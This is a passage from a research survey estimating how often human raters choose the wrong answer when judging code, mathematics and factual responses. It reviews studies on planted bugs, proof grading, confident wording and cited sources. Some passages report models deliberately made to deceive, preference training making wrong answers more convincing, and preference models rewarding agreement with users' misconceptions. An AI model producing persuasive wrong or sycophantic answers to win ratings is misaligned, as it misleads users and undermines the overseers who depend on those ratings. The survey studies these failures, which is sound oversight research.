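OpenAI tested more experienced reviewers, who also had more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments pointing out problems in code. To test it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran a model critic on the altered program three times and were asked to check that it missed the bug at least once.

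Other contractors from the same pool, which also supplied training data for ChatGPT, then reviewed the altered programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and took about 50 minutes per program. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. The paper shows the catch rates in charts but doesn't state the percentages.

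McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' results mainly to the short time they spent on each review, then to a lack of specialist knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. If they are right, the reviewers could have found many of the missed bugs with more time. Preference raters get much less than 50 minutes, so they presumably miss more.

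The contractors tried to keep bugs that a model had missed, which makes these bugs harder to find than typical ones, even though planted errors are often easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. The researchers also collected real ChatGPT bugs that a rater had noticed during ordinary labelling. Reviewers found these easier, as one would expect, because the sample excluded bugs that the first rater had missed. The catch rate for bugs in ordinary model output probably lies between the rates for these two sets.

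The researchers tested whether CriticGPT could help people by giving reviewers its comments as a first draft that they could edit. On the real ChatGPT bugs, these reviewers were much less likely to overlook a serious problem than reviewers working alone. Contractors who compared the finished reviews preferred assisted reviews to unaided human ones 60% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to the unaided ones 63% of the time, so adding a person didn't make the reviews more popular.

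CriticGPT's reviews contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than human reviews. People working with CriticGPT removed some of the false alarms, so their reviews had fewer than CriticGPT's but more than those by people working alone. False alarms matter for preference labels because a rater who believes one may reject a correct program. The researchers didn't test whether labels collected with CriticGPT's help produce a better model.

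CriticGPT was also tested on existing ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code, using answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When a second contractor rated such answers without help, 6% received a much lower rating. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with its critique, 24% received a much lower rating.

These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. If it had criticised half the answers, it would have found problems in 12% of all answers. The 24% may also be too high, because some contractors may have accepted a false criticism. The 6% may be too low, because the second contractor could easily miss a flaw that the first had missed. If second contractors noticed only half of the serious flaws, the true share would be 12%.

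An appendix to the paper describes an experiment that is closer to preference labelling. Contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to identify the correct one without running the code. This is twice the time Wen and colleagues allowed for a single program in their RLHF study. Both solutions came from a model, so the contractors couldn't rely on differences between human and machine style, as raters in CodePrefBench might have.

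The contractors' accuracy, which the paper again presents in a chart, fell sharply as the problems became harder. With enough sampling, the researchers could find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. Critiques from an early version of the critic model did not help significantly. A single wrong-choice rate for code would be misleading because the rate depends so heavily on the difficulty of the problems.

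The researchers had to generate many solutions to find a correct one for a problem hard enough to trouble the contractors. In ordinary use, the model would usually have produced two wrong solutions to such a problem, leaving the rater no correct one to choose. Models have become much better at programming since 2024, so raters presumably now see more difficult pairs with one correct and one wrong solution. Raters could therefore be choosing the wrong solution more often overall, even if they judge any given pair as well as before.

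### What else sways developers

Recent studies of developers' preferences have looked mainly at style. They have no gold labels for correctness, so they can't provide error rates, but they suggest what developers might base their choice on when neither program is obviously wrong.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 500 choices in each of three settings: code completions inside an editor, coding questions in Chatbot Arena, and edits to existing code. A language model scored each pair on features such as clarity and error handling. The researchers then estimated how much each feature influenced the developers' choices and those of 13 models used as judges.

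In chat, developers preferred shorter explanations, while the model judges preferred longer ones. Developers also gave more weight than the judges to details specific to their problem. In completions and edits, developers gave more weight than the judges to clear, explicit code, and in completions they gave less weight to whether the code appeared to do what was needed. These differences are relative to the judges, so they don't show that developers valued clarity above correctness.

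These results make it harder to say which features fool developers. The participants who believed ChatGPT's wrong answers in 2023 mentioned its comprehensive explanations, but the developers in Chatbot Arena seem to have disliked long explanations. Users may have grown tired of them, or people may value a full explanation more when learning than when trying to finish a task.

Developers also differ from one another. For 30 examples in each setting, Mittal and colleagues compared the original user's choice with the majority choice of other annotators. The two matched on 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits, with margins of error of 13 to 17 points. Similarly, when developers compared 309 pairs of programs by general preference for CodePrefBench, the researchers kept only 145 pairs after dropping those without a consistent preference.

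In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) measured differences of taste more directly. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair were both meant to work but differed in one respect, such as the amount of commenting. For each pair, three of the 73 experts were told what the difference was and rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

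| Difference between the programs | Average gap between two experts' ratings |
|---|---|
| Amount of commenting | 1.93 |
| Division into functions and modules | 1.81 |
| Computational complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |

Two people who each picked a number from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average, so the experts' ratings of commenting were about as far apart as random ones. The individual experts weren't necessarily guessing, since one may consistently like comments while another finds them distracting. They also disagreed about computational complexity, or how the time or memory a program needs grows with the size of its input. Mokhova and colleagues examined some of these disagreements and found that one rater might consider the worst case and another the average case.

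Such tastes could affect the wrong-choice rate wherever raters can't tell which program is correct. In CodePrefBench, the majority vote produced no clear winner on 19% of the correctness pairs. If the raters had been forced to choose, a preference for code divided into many small functions could have decided some of those pairs. Tastes that vary from person to person would mostly add noise. They would raise the rate above chance only if incorrect programs tended to have the features that raters like.

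### Larger changes

The code in these experiments was mostly short. In CriticGPT's training data, the average answer was between about 310 and 400 tokens, and McAleese and colleagues note that their test programs did not involve several files or require reviewers to navigate a project. They add that a complex bug may be spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain. The edits that Mittal and colleagues studied had a median of 136 lines of code, but the two versions typically differed by only nine lines.

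None of these studies measured how often raters choose the wrong one of two changes to a whole software project, which is the kind of work coding agents now do. Raters would have more code to check, and a bug might appear only when the new code interacts with a file they haven't opened. But they could run the project, and BigCodeArena voters, who could run both programs, agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The error rate could therefore depend more on whether raters can run good tests than on the size of the change.

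Gold labels also become harder to obtain. In a separate experiment, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make 48 changes to Java files from real projects. They could build the projects for only 13 of the files, so they judged the other 35 by reading the code. They counted a change as successful if its logic matched the developers' own version, and 22 of the 48 did. Several failures compiled but handled fewer unusual inputs than the developers' code, so a rater who checked only that the program compiled would have accepted them. But a valid solution that used different logic could also have counted as a failure, and a rater who preferred it would have appeared to be fooled.

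## Error rates on mathematics

When a mathematics problem has a known final answer, anyone can check a result against it without following the reasoning, roughly as tests check a program. But raters don't always judge final answers. They may have to find the first wrong step in a solution, or grade a proof, which may have no number to check. A person can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so the error rates for different tasks aren't interchangeable.

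### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A faulty solution can reach the right answer. For example, striking out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. A pattern guessed from a few small cases may also turn out to be right, even without a proof.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with a right final answer contain a wrong step. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step, if any, in solutions from 12 open-weight models in the Qwen and Llama families. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both olympiad problems). The experts counted missing justifications as errors, so some of these solutions may have been incomplete rather than false.

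These error rates make final answers less reliable as gold labels. When a rater compares two Omni-MATH solutions that both reach the right answer, a check of final answers counts both as correct. If 51.8% of such solutions are flawed, independently of each other, about half of these pairs contain exactly one sound solution, and the check can't detect a rater who prefers the flawed one. Newer models presumably make fewer such errors on the same problems, but the share of flawed solutions rose with difficulty for all the models tested.

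### Judging final answers

Zhu and colleagues tested how well people judge final answers to 40 competition problems from MATH500. The problems were about as hard as those in the American Mathematics Competitions for high-school students. The 19 participants were undergraduates who had passed a screening test in which they judged six solutions. Each judged eight answers shown alone and eight shown with the model's explanation. They had up to four minutes per answer, couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator, and earned more if they were more accurate.

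Participants were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the explanation. This difference is well within sampling error, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as a slight decrease. The participants gave about 287 judgments, or roughly 144 in each condition, so the 2.7-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The explanations could have lowered accuracy by more than ten points or raised it by about six. The true margin is probably wider, because the same people judged several answers and there were only 40 problems.

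Both figures reflect how the researchers chose the problems, so neither is a natural error rate. The researchers grouped problems by whether the answer was right and whether a language model had judged it correctly without an explanation, then chose ten for each of the four combinations. As a result, half the answers were wrong, and half were ones a language model had misjudged. In ordinary use, both shares would depend on the model and the questions. Seventeen of the 304 planned judgments are also missing. If those participants ran out of time, the results leave out some of the hardest cases.

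The paper doesn't report how often people accepted wrong answers. Since about half the answers were wrong, an overall error rate of 19.1% with explanations is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to about 38%, the rate if every mistake was accepting a wrong answer.

### Do better models make errors easier to spot?

To measure whether explanations help a rater, Zhu and colleagues propose a balanced score, v_bal. A rater first judges each answer without its explanation. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups and measure how accurately a rater judges each group with the explanation:

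- v_FP: wrong answers that the rater had accepted.
- v_TN: wrong answers that the rater had rejected.
- v_FN: right answers that the rater had rejected.
- v_TP: right answers that the rater had accepted.

The score is the plain average of the four accuracies:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4.

A rater who accepts every answer after reading the explanation scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, so v_bal is 0.5 however accurate the model is. A rater who repeats every earlier judgment also scores 0.5. The score is higher only if the explanations correct more of the rater's mistakes than they create.

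Zhu and colleagues then used v_bal to compare models, this time with language models as the raters (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Over successive stages of training, the accuracy of two small models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while v_bal changed little. On GSM8K, the raters caught 71.7% of the wrong Tulu answers in the v_FP group before direct preference optimisation and 60.2% afterwards. Among seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest v_bal, mainly because the raters were worse at recognising their wrong answers.

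The researchers suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. Another explanation is that a more accurate model gets only the harder questions wrong, and mistakes on those are difficult to spot however the model writes. Sorting answers by the rater's earlier judgment removes only part of this difference in difficulty. Wen and colleagues addressed it more directly by using human raters in a matched comparison of wrong answers from before and after RLHF. The scores for the strongest models may also be noisy, because a model that answers 95% of 200 questions correctly leaves only ten wrong answers to divide between two of the four groups.

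It isn't clear that the results apply to people. When the language models and the participants both saw the explanations, their judgments agreed with an average kappa of 0.50. But the participants were right 80.9% of the time and the models 84.8%, and two raters with these accuracies would reach a kappa of about 0.43 even if their errors were independent. Most of the agreement comes from both being right, so it is weak evidence that the same wrong answers convince both.

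People may also respond differently from model raters to how a solution is presented. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting explanations as numbered steps or in simpler language did not consistently help the model raters, and on GSM8K it lowered v_bal for all three models whose explanations they rewrote. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), which had 125 participants, people detected errors 73.5% of the time in ordinary step-by-step solutions and 85.6% of the time when an interactive graph displayed the reasoning. They were also slightly faster with the graph (58 seconds versus 65). The two results don't contradict each other, because an interactive graph is a bigger change than rewritten text, but tests on language models can't measure how much a better interface would help a human rater.

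One kind of rewriting did help the model raters on mathematics. Another model compared the solution with alternative solutions to the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out inconsistencies. This gave the raters new information, which a change of style does not, and raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08.

### Finding the first wrong step

People with no special training can agree almost perfectly on where a solution goes wrong if the task is simple enough. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked at least three people to check each of 300 solutions to four tasks, including sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.979 and 0.998. The researchers had chosen tasks where mistakes were likely to be unambiguous.

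Annotators could agree this much and still miss mistakes. In the arithmetic task, 255 of the 300 solutions had a wrong final answer, but the annotators marked a wrong step in only 238, so at least 17 solutions with a wrong answer had no marked mistake. Some of those answers may have been right but in an unexpected format, because the researchers accepted only exact matches.

Other researchers had much more trouble with untrained annotators. For *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-3's reasoning on grade-school mathematics and reading comprehension. They struggled to get accurate labels from anonymous crowd workers, even at an average of more than $30 an hour, and used five experts instead, who took about two and a half minutes per example. The difference in tasks may explain part of the contrast. Tyen and colleagues' annotators only had to say whether each step was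 correct and stopped at the first mistake, whereas Golovneva and colleagues asked nine questions about every step, including whether it was redundant and whether it contradicted common knowledge.

Filtering makes it hard to tell how accurate published step labels are. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators marked the first major mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems. The researchers removed about 20% of the data because an annotator often disagreed with others or because annotators had flagged the problem as ambiguous. They reported the rate of faulty reasoning as a range, from the rate when both raters had to mark a mistake to the rate when one was enough, and acknowledged significant noise in these rates.

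The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) to train reward models that score individual steps. Labellers judged steps in solutions to MATH problems. The full dataset contains 1,085,590 step labels, of which about 800,000 remain after removing quality-control items and steps for which the labeller couldn't complete the task. This filter presumably removes some of the hardest steps to judge.

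Before the main phase of PRM800K, labellers had to match the researchers' gold labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. This threshold doesn't measure the labels' accuracy. Most labellers may have been well above it, but someone who agreed with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run would still have had about a 28% chance of passing. The gold labels were also lenient, since the researchers marked which steps it would be reasonable to call incorrect.

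Even experts have difficulty with harder problems. ProcessBench's annotators told Zheng and colleagues that they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, although they only had to find mistakes. The researchers then gave them reference solutions. Three experts checked each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three gave the same verdict, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the remaining solutions.

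| Problems | All three agreed, flawed solutions | All three agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions, so the true level of agreement was lower. With the discarded solutions included, the first three experts gave the same verdict on only about 46% of solutions.

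These disagreements don't mean that experts often accept flawed solutions, because two experts may both see that a solution is wrong but choose different steps as the first mistake. On a correct solution, they agree if neither finds an error. A preference label may only require knowing that one solution is wrong, so these disagreements probably overstate how often experts would choose the wrong solution from a pair. But preference raters don't usually have a reference solution to consult.

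Disagreement also remains in other subjects. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), three annotators with bachelor's degrees marked the first wrong step in scientific and logical reasoning. On 8% to 28% of the retained solutions, depending on the subject, only two of the three agreed. The researchers discarded about 15% of the data.

### Agreeing on why an answer is wrong

Raters can agree that an answer is wrong without agreeing on the reason. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had native speakers of 11 languages and Claude Sonnet 5 review the same 179 language-model solutions to grade-school word problems. Both the people and Claude had the reference answer. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was right (kappa = 0.932), but this doesn't show that they could have judged it without the reference.

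For each answer they considered wrong, the reviewers also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Their kappa with Claude on this question was only 0.093. Beesetty then asked a second native speaker of each language to review the wrong answers. The two human reviewers agreed much better with each other, with a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 answers where both gave a definite verdict.

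Agreement with Claude was low largely because Claude had received a broader definition than the people had, and no example. When Beesetty gave it the human instructions, its kappa with the second reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the answers where both gave a definite verdict. People can therefore apply such a category fairly consistently, at least on simple problems, but two studies that define it differently may report very different causes of failure for the same solutions.

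### Grading proofs

Proofs are the hardest of these tasks to score, because a grader has to decide whether each inference is valid and how much a gap matters. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, had several people independently grade answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders.

| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the end result was correct | 93.7% |
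| Whether the answer showed mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| Whether the logic was incorrect | 66.7% |
| Overall progress from 0 to 3, same grade | 56.2% |
| Overall progress from 0 to 3, within one point | 89.6% |

The graders agreed far more often about the result than about the argument. If half the answers had incorrect logic, and graders were equally accurate and made independent errors, 66.7% agreement on the logic would imply that each grader was right about 79% of the time. But if graders marked only 20% of answers as having incorrect logic, two people assigning that label at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time, so the observed agreement would be no better than chance. The researchers expect their usual graders to be more reliable, because those graders know more about the subject of their own questions than the extra graders did.

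Graders may feel certain about proofs even when disagreements are common, since a grader who misses a gap has no reason to feel unsure about it. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges marked model-written proofs as correct or incorrect and could flag a judgment as uncertain, but they flagged fewer than 3% of their judgments.

Partway through that project, the researchers began showing judges summaries written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without its verdicts. The judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts about as often as before, and the researchers concluded that the summaries hadn't biased them. This comparison could detect whether judges had started to follow the model's opinion in general, but it is less suited to detecting an occasional gap that they overlooked because of a smooth summary.

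Other projects correct grades after experts disagree. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), five experts graded model-written proofs from 0 to 7, and two of them independently graded more than 40% of the proofs. They discussed disagreements until they agreed on a grade. The experts worked together in meeting rooms and could consult an AI-generated judgment, so their final grades are not independent evidence. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, brought in a third expert when two graders disagreed. Its 48 graders marked only problems in fields where they had published, and spent more than 1,000 hours in total. Neither procedure catches a gap in a proof that both graders missed.

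In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), human experts and a language model each graded 840 solutions from 14 models to olympiad-style proof problems. The human and automatic average grades for each model had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. As with the VisionArena scores, high correlations between averages are little evidence that individual grades are accurate. On individual solutions, the human and automatic grades most often differed over whether a proof was incorrect or partly correct. The researchers think their automatic grader may notice details that people overlook, so some of its apparent mistakes could be mistakes by the experts. They still recommend using it alongside human graders.

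No published study appears to have measured how often people prefer the wrong one of two answers to a research-level mathematics question. The IMProofBench figures allow only a rough guess. If a specialist correctly judges 79% of sound proofs and 79% of flawed ones, and picks at random when two proofs seem equally good, the specialist would choose the flawed proof in about 21% of pairs with one of each. The true rate would be higher if specialists tend to overlook the same gaps. A rater with less knowledge and only a few minutes would presumably do worse.

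## Error rates on factual questions

To check a factual claim, such as whether grapefruit interferes with a certain drug, a rater has to compare it with their own memory, search results, or a source the answer cites, because there are no tests to run and often no reasoning steps to follow. Any of these checks can fail, and raters paid per task have little time to search or read sources.

### Memory, search and cited sources

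Raters can check a factual answer most quickly from memory, but they may never have learned the fact, and some of what they remember is false. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, needed questions that most people couldn't answer unaided. They tested 32 two-option questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. If everyone had guessed, about 14 of the 32 would have met that standard by chance, so the result suggests ignorance more than widespread false beliefs.

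Searching can correct both problems, but it is slow. The graduate students who relabelled Chatbot Arena votes with search engines took three to five minutes per comparison. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told crowd raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 for each pair of responses. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair while also looking for several other kinds of error. In that time, a rater can look up only one or two claims, and will probably pick ones that already seem doubtful.

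The source cited for a claim may not support it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three language models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. They judged between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims unsupported, depending on how strict the judge was. The videos seldom contradicted the claims outright. More often, Gemini had added a detail that wasn't in the video or had exaggerated its content. A rater who skims the video just to check that it is on topic would miss both. An unsupported claim can still be true, so these percentages aren't error rates for the answers.

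### The weight of factual errors in overall scores

Raters who can find a factual error may still give it little weight. To test this, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models available in 2023 wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowd raters marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error. A different group scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

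The researchers then fitted a regression in which each type of error takes a fixed amount off the score:

score = base − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − … − w₁₀x₁₀.

Here x₁ indicates whether the first type of error is present, and w₁ is the number of points deducted for it. The weights come from a lasso regression, which sets a weight to zero when the data give it little support. Six types of error kept a weight above zero. The other four each occurred in fewer than 1% of responses. Responses lost the most points for refusing a reasonable request, and far fewer for factual errors or for misrepresenting the prompt.

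Raters may still care about facts, since the people who gave the scores may not have noticed the errors that the other group marked. The marks were also less reliable for factual errors than for refusals, with agreement of 0.64 and 0.94 respectively on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure. Unreliable marks make the estimated weight of an error smaller. If a factual error lowered a score by one point, but half the marked responses contained no error, the marked responses would score at most half a point lower on average than the others.

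Checking for errors may lead raters to give them more weight. The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every type of error, their scores correlated more strongly with the marks than the other group's scores did. But some of this difference would appear anyway, because a person's score should fit their own marks better than another person's marks.

Raters' overall impressions of a response also influenced the errors they marked. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of a response and then find errors to match it. If so, raters would also mark fewer errors in a polished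 response.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the responses by giving the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, in simple or complex language. They collected 1,500 responses, again from 2023 models, and crowd raters marked errors as before. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves and treated their own verdicts as gold labels, though they acknowledge that these weren't strictly unbiased. The table leaves out refusals. Its last column is the smallest share of faulty responses that the raters could have missed, assuming every error they marked was real.

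| Style requested | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found one | Missed by the crowd, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

The last column resembles a very high false positive rate. But one wrong detail in a how-to guide was enough for a response to count as faulty, so many of the responses the crowd passed were probably still useful. The crowd's figures also combine several people's marks, by majority in the first experiment and by a similar procedure here. If four raters each independently noticed 30% of the faulty responses, combining their marks would catch only about 22%. An individual rater may therefore have missed fewer errors than the table suggests.

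The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 responses per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The effect of tone doesn't depend on that difference. If the true error rate was about 19.5% for cautious, ordinary and authoritative responses alike, the crowd found at most 36% of the errors in cautious text, 22% in ordinary text and 11% in authoritative text.

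These figures can't show whether cautious wording helped raters find real errors. A rater who reads "I'm not sure, but" may mark an error without checking, and some of those marks will be false alarms. Either way, when the wrong answer in a pair sounds certain and the right one sounds hesitant, tone would push the label towards the wrong answer. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowd marked.

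### Length, grammar and planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves, so they knew which answers were wrong. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions and edited them by hand where necessary. Half were about 100 words long and half about 50. Some were correct, some contained minor factual errors such as an invented name, and some contained major ones. Others were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. They compared every pair of answers for the same question in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons.

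On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, 377 crowd raters chose the answer they thought was better or declared a tie. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting. Another 20 people judged 200 of the comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. Wu and Aji call these 20 people experts, but selected them for having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not for their knowledge of the subjects.

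The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess. If answers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win, with a tie counted as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Applying it to the published ratings gives an estimate of how often raters preferred the answer with factual errors.

| Answer with factual errors (100 words) | Alternative | Crowd preferred the errors | Experts preferred the errors |
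|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | Correct, 100 words | 48% | 46% |
| Several minor | Correct, 100 words | 42% | 31% |
| Several major | Correct, 100 words | 41% | 17% |
| Several major | Correct, 50 words | 58% | 31% |
| Several major | Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 51% | 22% |

Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so the experts' percentages could be off by 15 points or more. The difference between the groups on major errors is still large. One minor error made almost no difference to either group, probably because few people will look up the name of a meditation teacher.

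The crowd's 41% probably reflects inattention more than deception. One of the answers with major errors advised people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and take up an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga, which raters could doubt without looking anything up. Crowd and expert choices agreed barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.08. But by the same formula, the crowd raters preferred the longer of two correct answers 67% of the time, so they weren't simply clicking at random. They seem to have noticed length, which takes no reading, and mostly ignored content.

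In a follow-up, raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which made little difference to the crowd's judgments. On accuracy, the crowd rated the short correct answers 963 and the short answers with major errors 955, which implies that it would prefer the correct answer about 51% of the time. Better instructions may not help if raters don't read the answers closely.

### Plausible misconceptions

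*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used falsehoods that are much easier to believe. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The researchers gathered 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A language model then wrote one reply that corrected the user and another that defended the misconception. To make the second reply convincing, the researchers instructed the model to deceive, generated 4,096 attempts, and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

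Five crowd raters compared each pair of replies, which gave 1,330 labels. Raters were asked only which reply was better and were told not to check facts elsewhere, so they had to rely on memory and the replies. Each comparison is a mixed pair, and the result is a wrong-choice rate in this report's sense, though for replies that a model wrote to mislead.

Raters usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. The paper shows the human rates in a chart without stating the percentages. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the defence higher than the detailed correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction was a bare statement such as "I don't think that's right", the model scored the defence higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

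Part of the trend may come from errors in the gold labels. The researchers divided the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by the probability that Claude 2 gave to each being true, and they admit that some may in fact be true. A model is likely to give a true statement a high probability, so any such mistakes would collect at the hardest levels. Those levels include some clear falsehoods, such as the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, and some arguable claims, such as that processed food has made human diets worse than they used to be. With about 33 statements per level, three that were actually true could raise a level's apparent wrong-choice rate by up to 9 points.

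The crowd raters were judging someone else's misconception, so Sharma and colleagues expected the raters' labels to be more reliable than the user's own. Users of public voting sites judge answers to their own prompts and may be looking for agreement.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters favored agreement in ordinary preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons for 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

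*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines the same data, along with Chatbot Arena and a third dataset, Community Alignment, and takes into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the effect varied in size between datasets, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Some of the apparent reward for agreement is therefore a reward for correctly telling users they are right. The 6 points are an upper limit on the effect of any one feature, and rater error must account for less than that.

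### Explanations

The experiments described so far used models from 2023. Kim and colleagues studied GPT-4o in 2024, first by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of these (69%) the participant gave the same wrong answer. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Participants' average confidence was 6.15 on a seven-point scale when they accepted a wrong answer, compared with 5.97 when they accepted a correct one.

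For the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight of the questions that had proved hard in the pilot. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but couldn't search for themselves.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. But when an explanation contradicted itself, people agreed with wrong answers less often than when they saw no explanation. Readers who know nothing about a subject can still notice that two sentences can't both be true. They can't catch a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent, and newer models presumably contradict themselves less often.

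The same pattern had appeared in a smaller experiment with 16 people per condition, *Large language models help humans verify truthfulness except when they are convincingly wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). As Kim and colleagues describe it, people checking facts relied more on the model when it explained its answers, even if they were wrong, though inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce this reliance. Explanations therefore make a rater more accurate when the model is usually right and less accurate when it is usually wrong. On a mixed pair, where both answers normally come with explanations, the two effects would partly cancel out, and the answer with the more convincing explanation would have the advantage.

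In the mathematics experiment by Zhu and colleagues, explanations had no clear effect on accuracy. Mathematics may differ from factual questions because a reader can follow a calculation line by line, whereas the explanation of a factual answer is mostly more facts that the reader can't check either.

### Citations

In the experiment with Theta, links made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. In the earlier sessions with ChatGPT, participants who had checked sources rejected its wrong answer in seven cases and accepted it in four, but they had chosen when to look at sources, so the comparison isn't a fair test. The links in the main experiment were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all were real and relevant, and that they mostly led to accurate information, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding the right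 answer.

Raters who don't open the links may prefer answers that have more of them, as Anthropic's crowd raters seem to have done with web addresses that didn't work. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, looked for this preference in 12,652 votes on 13 models that search the web, which they collected on a section of Chatbot Arena between March and May 2025. They added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model and estimated a coefficient for each. If both models are otherwise equally good, an answer that exceeds its rival by one unit of a feature with coefficient β wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)).

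| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

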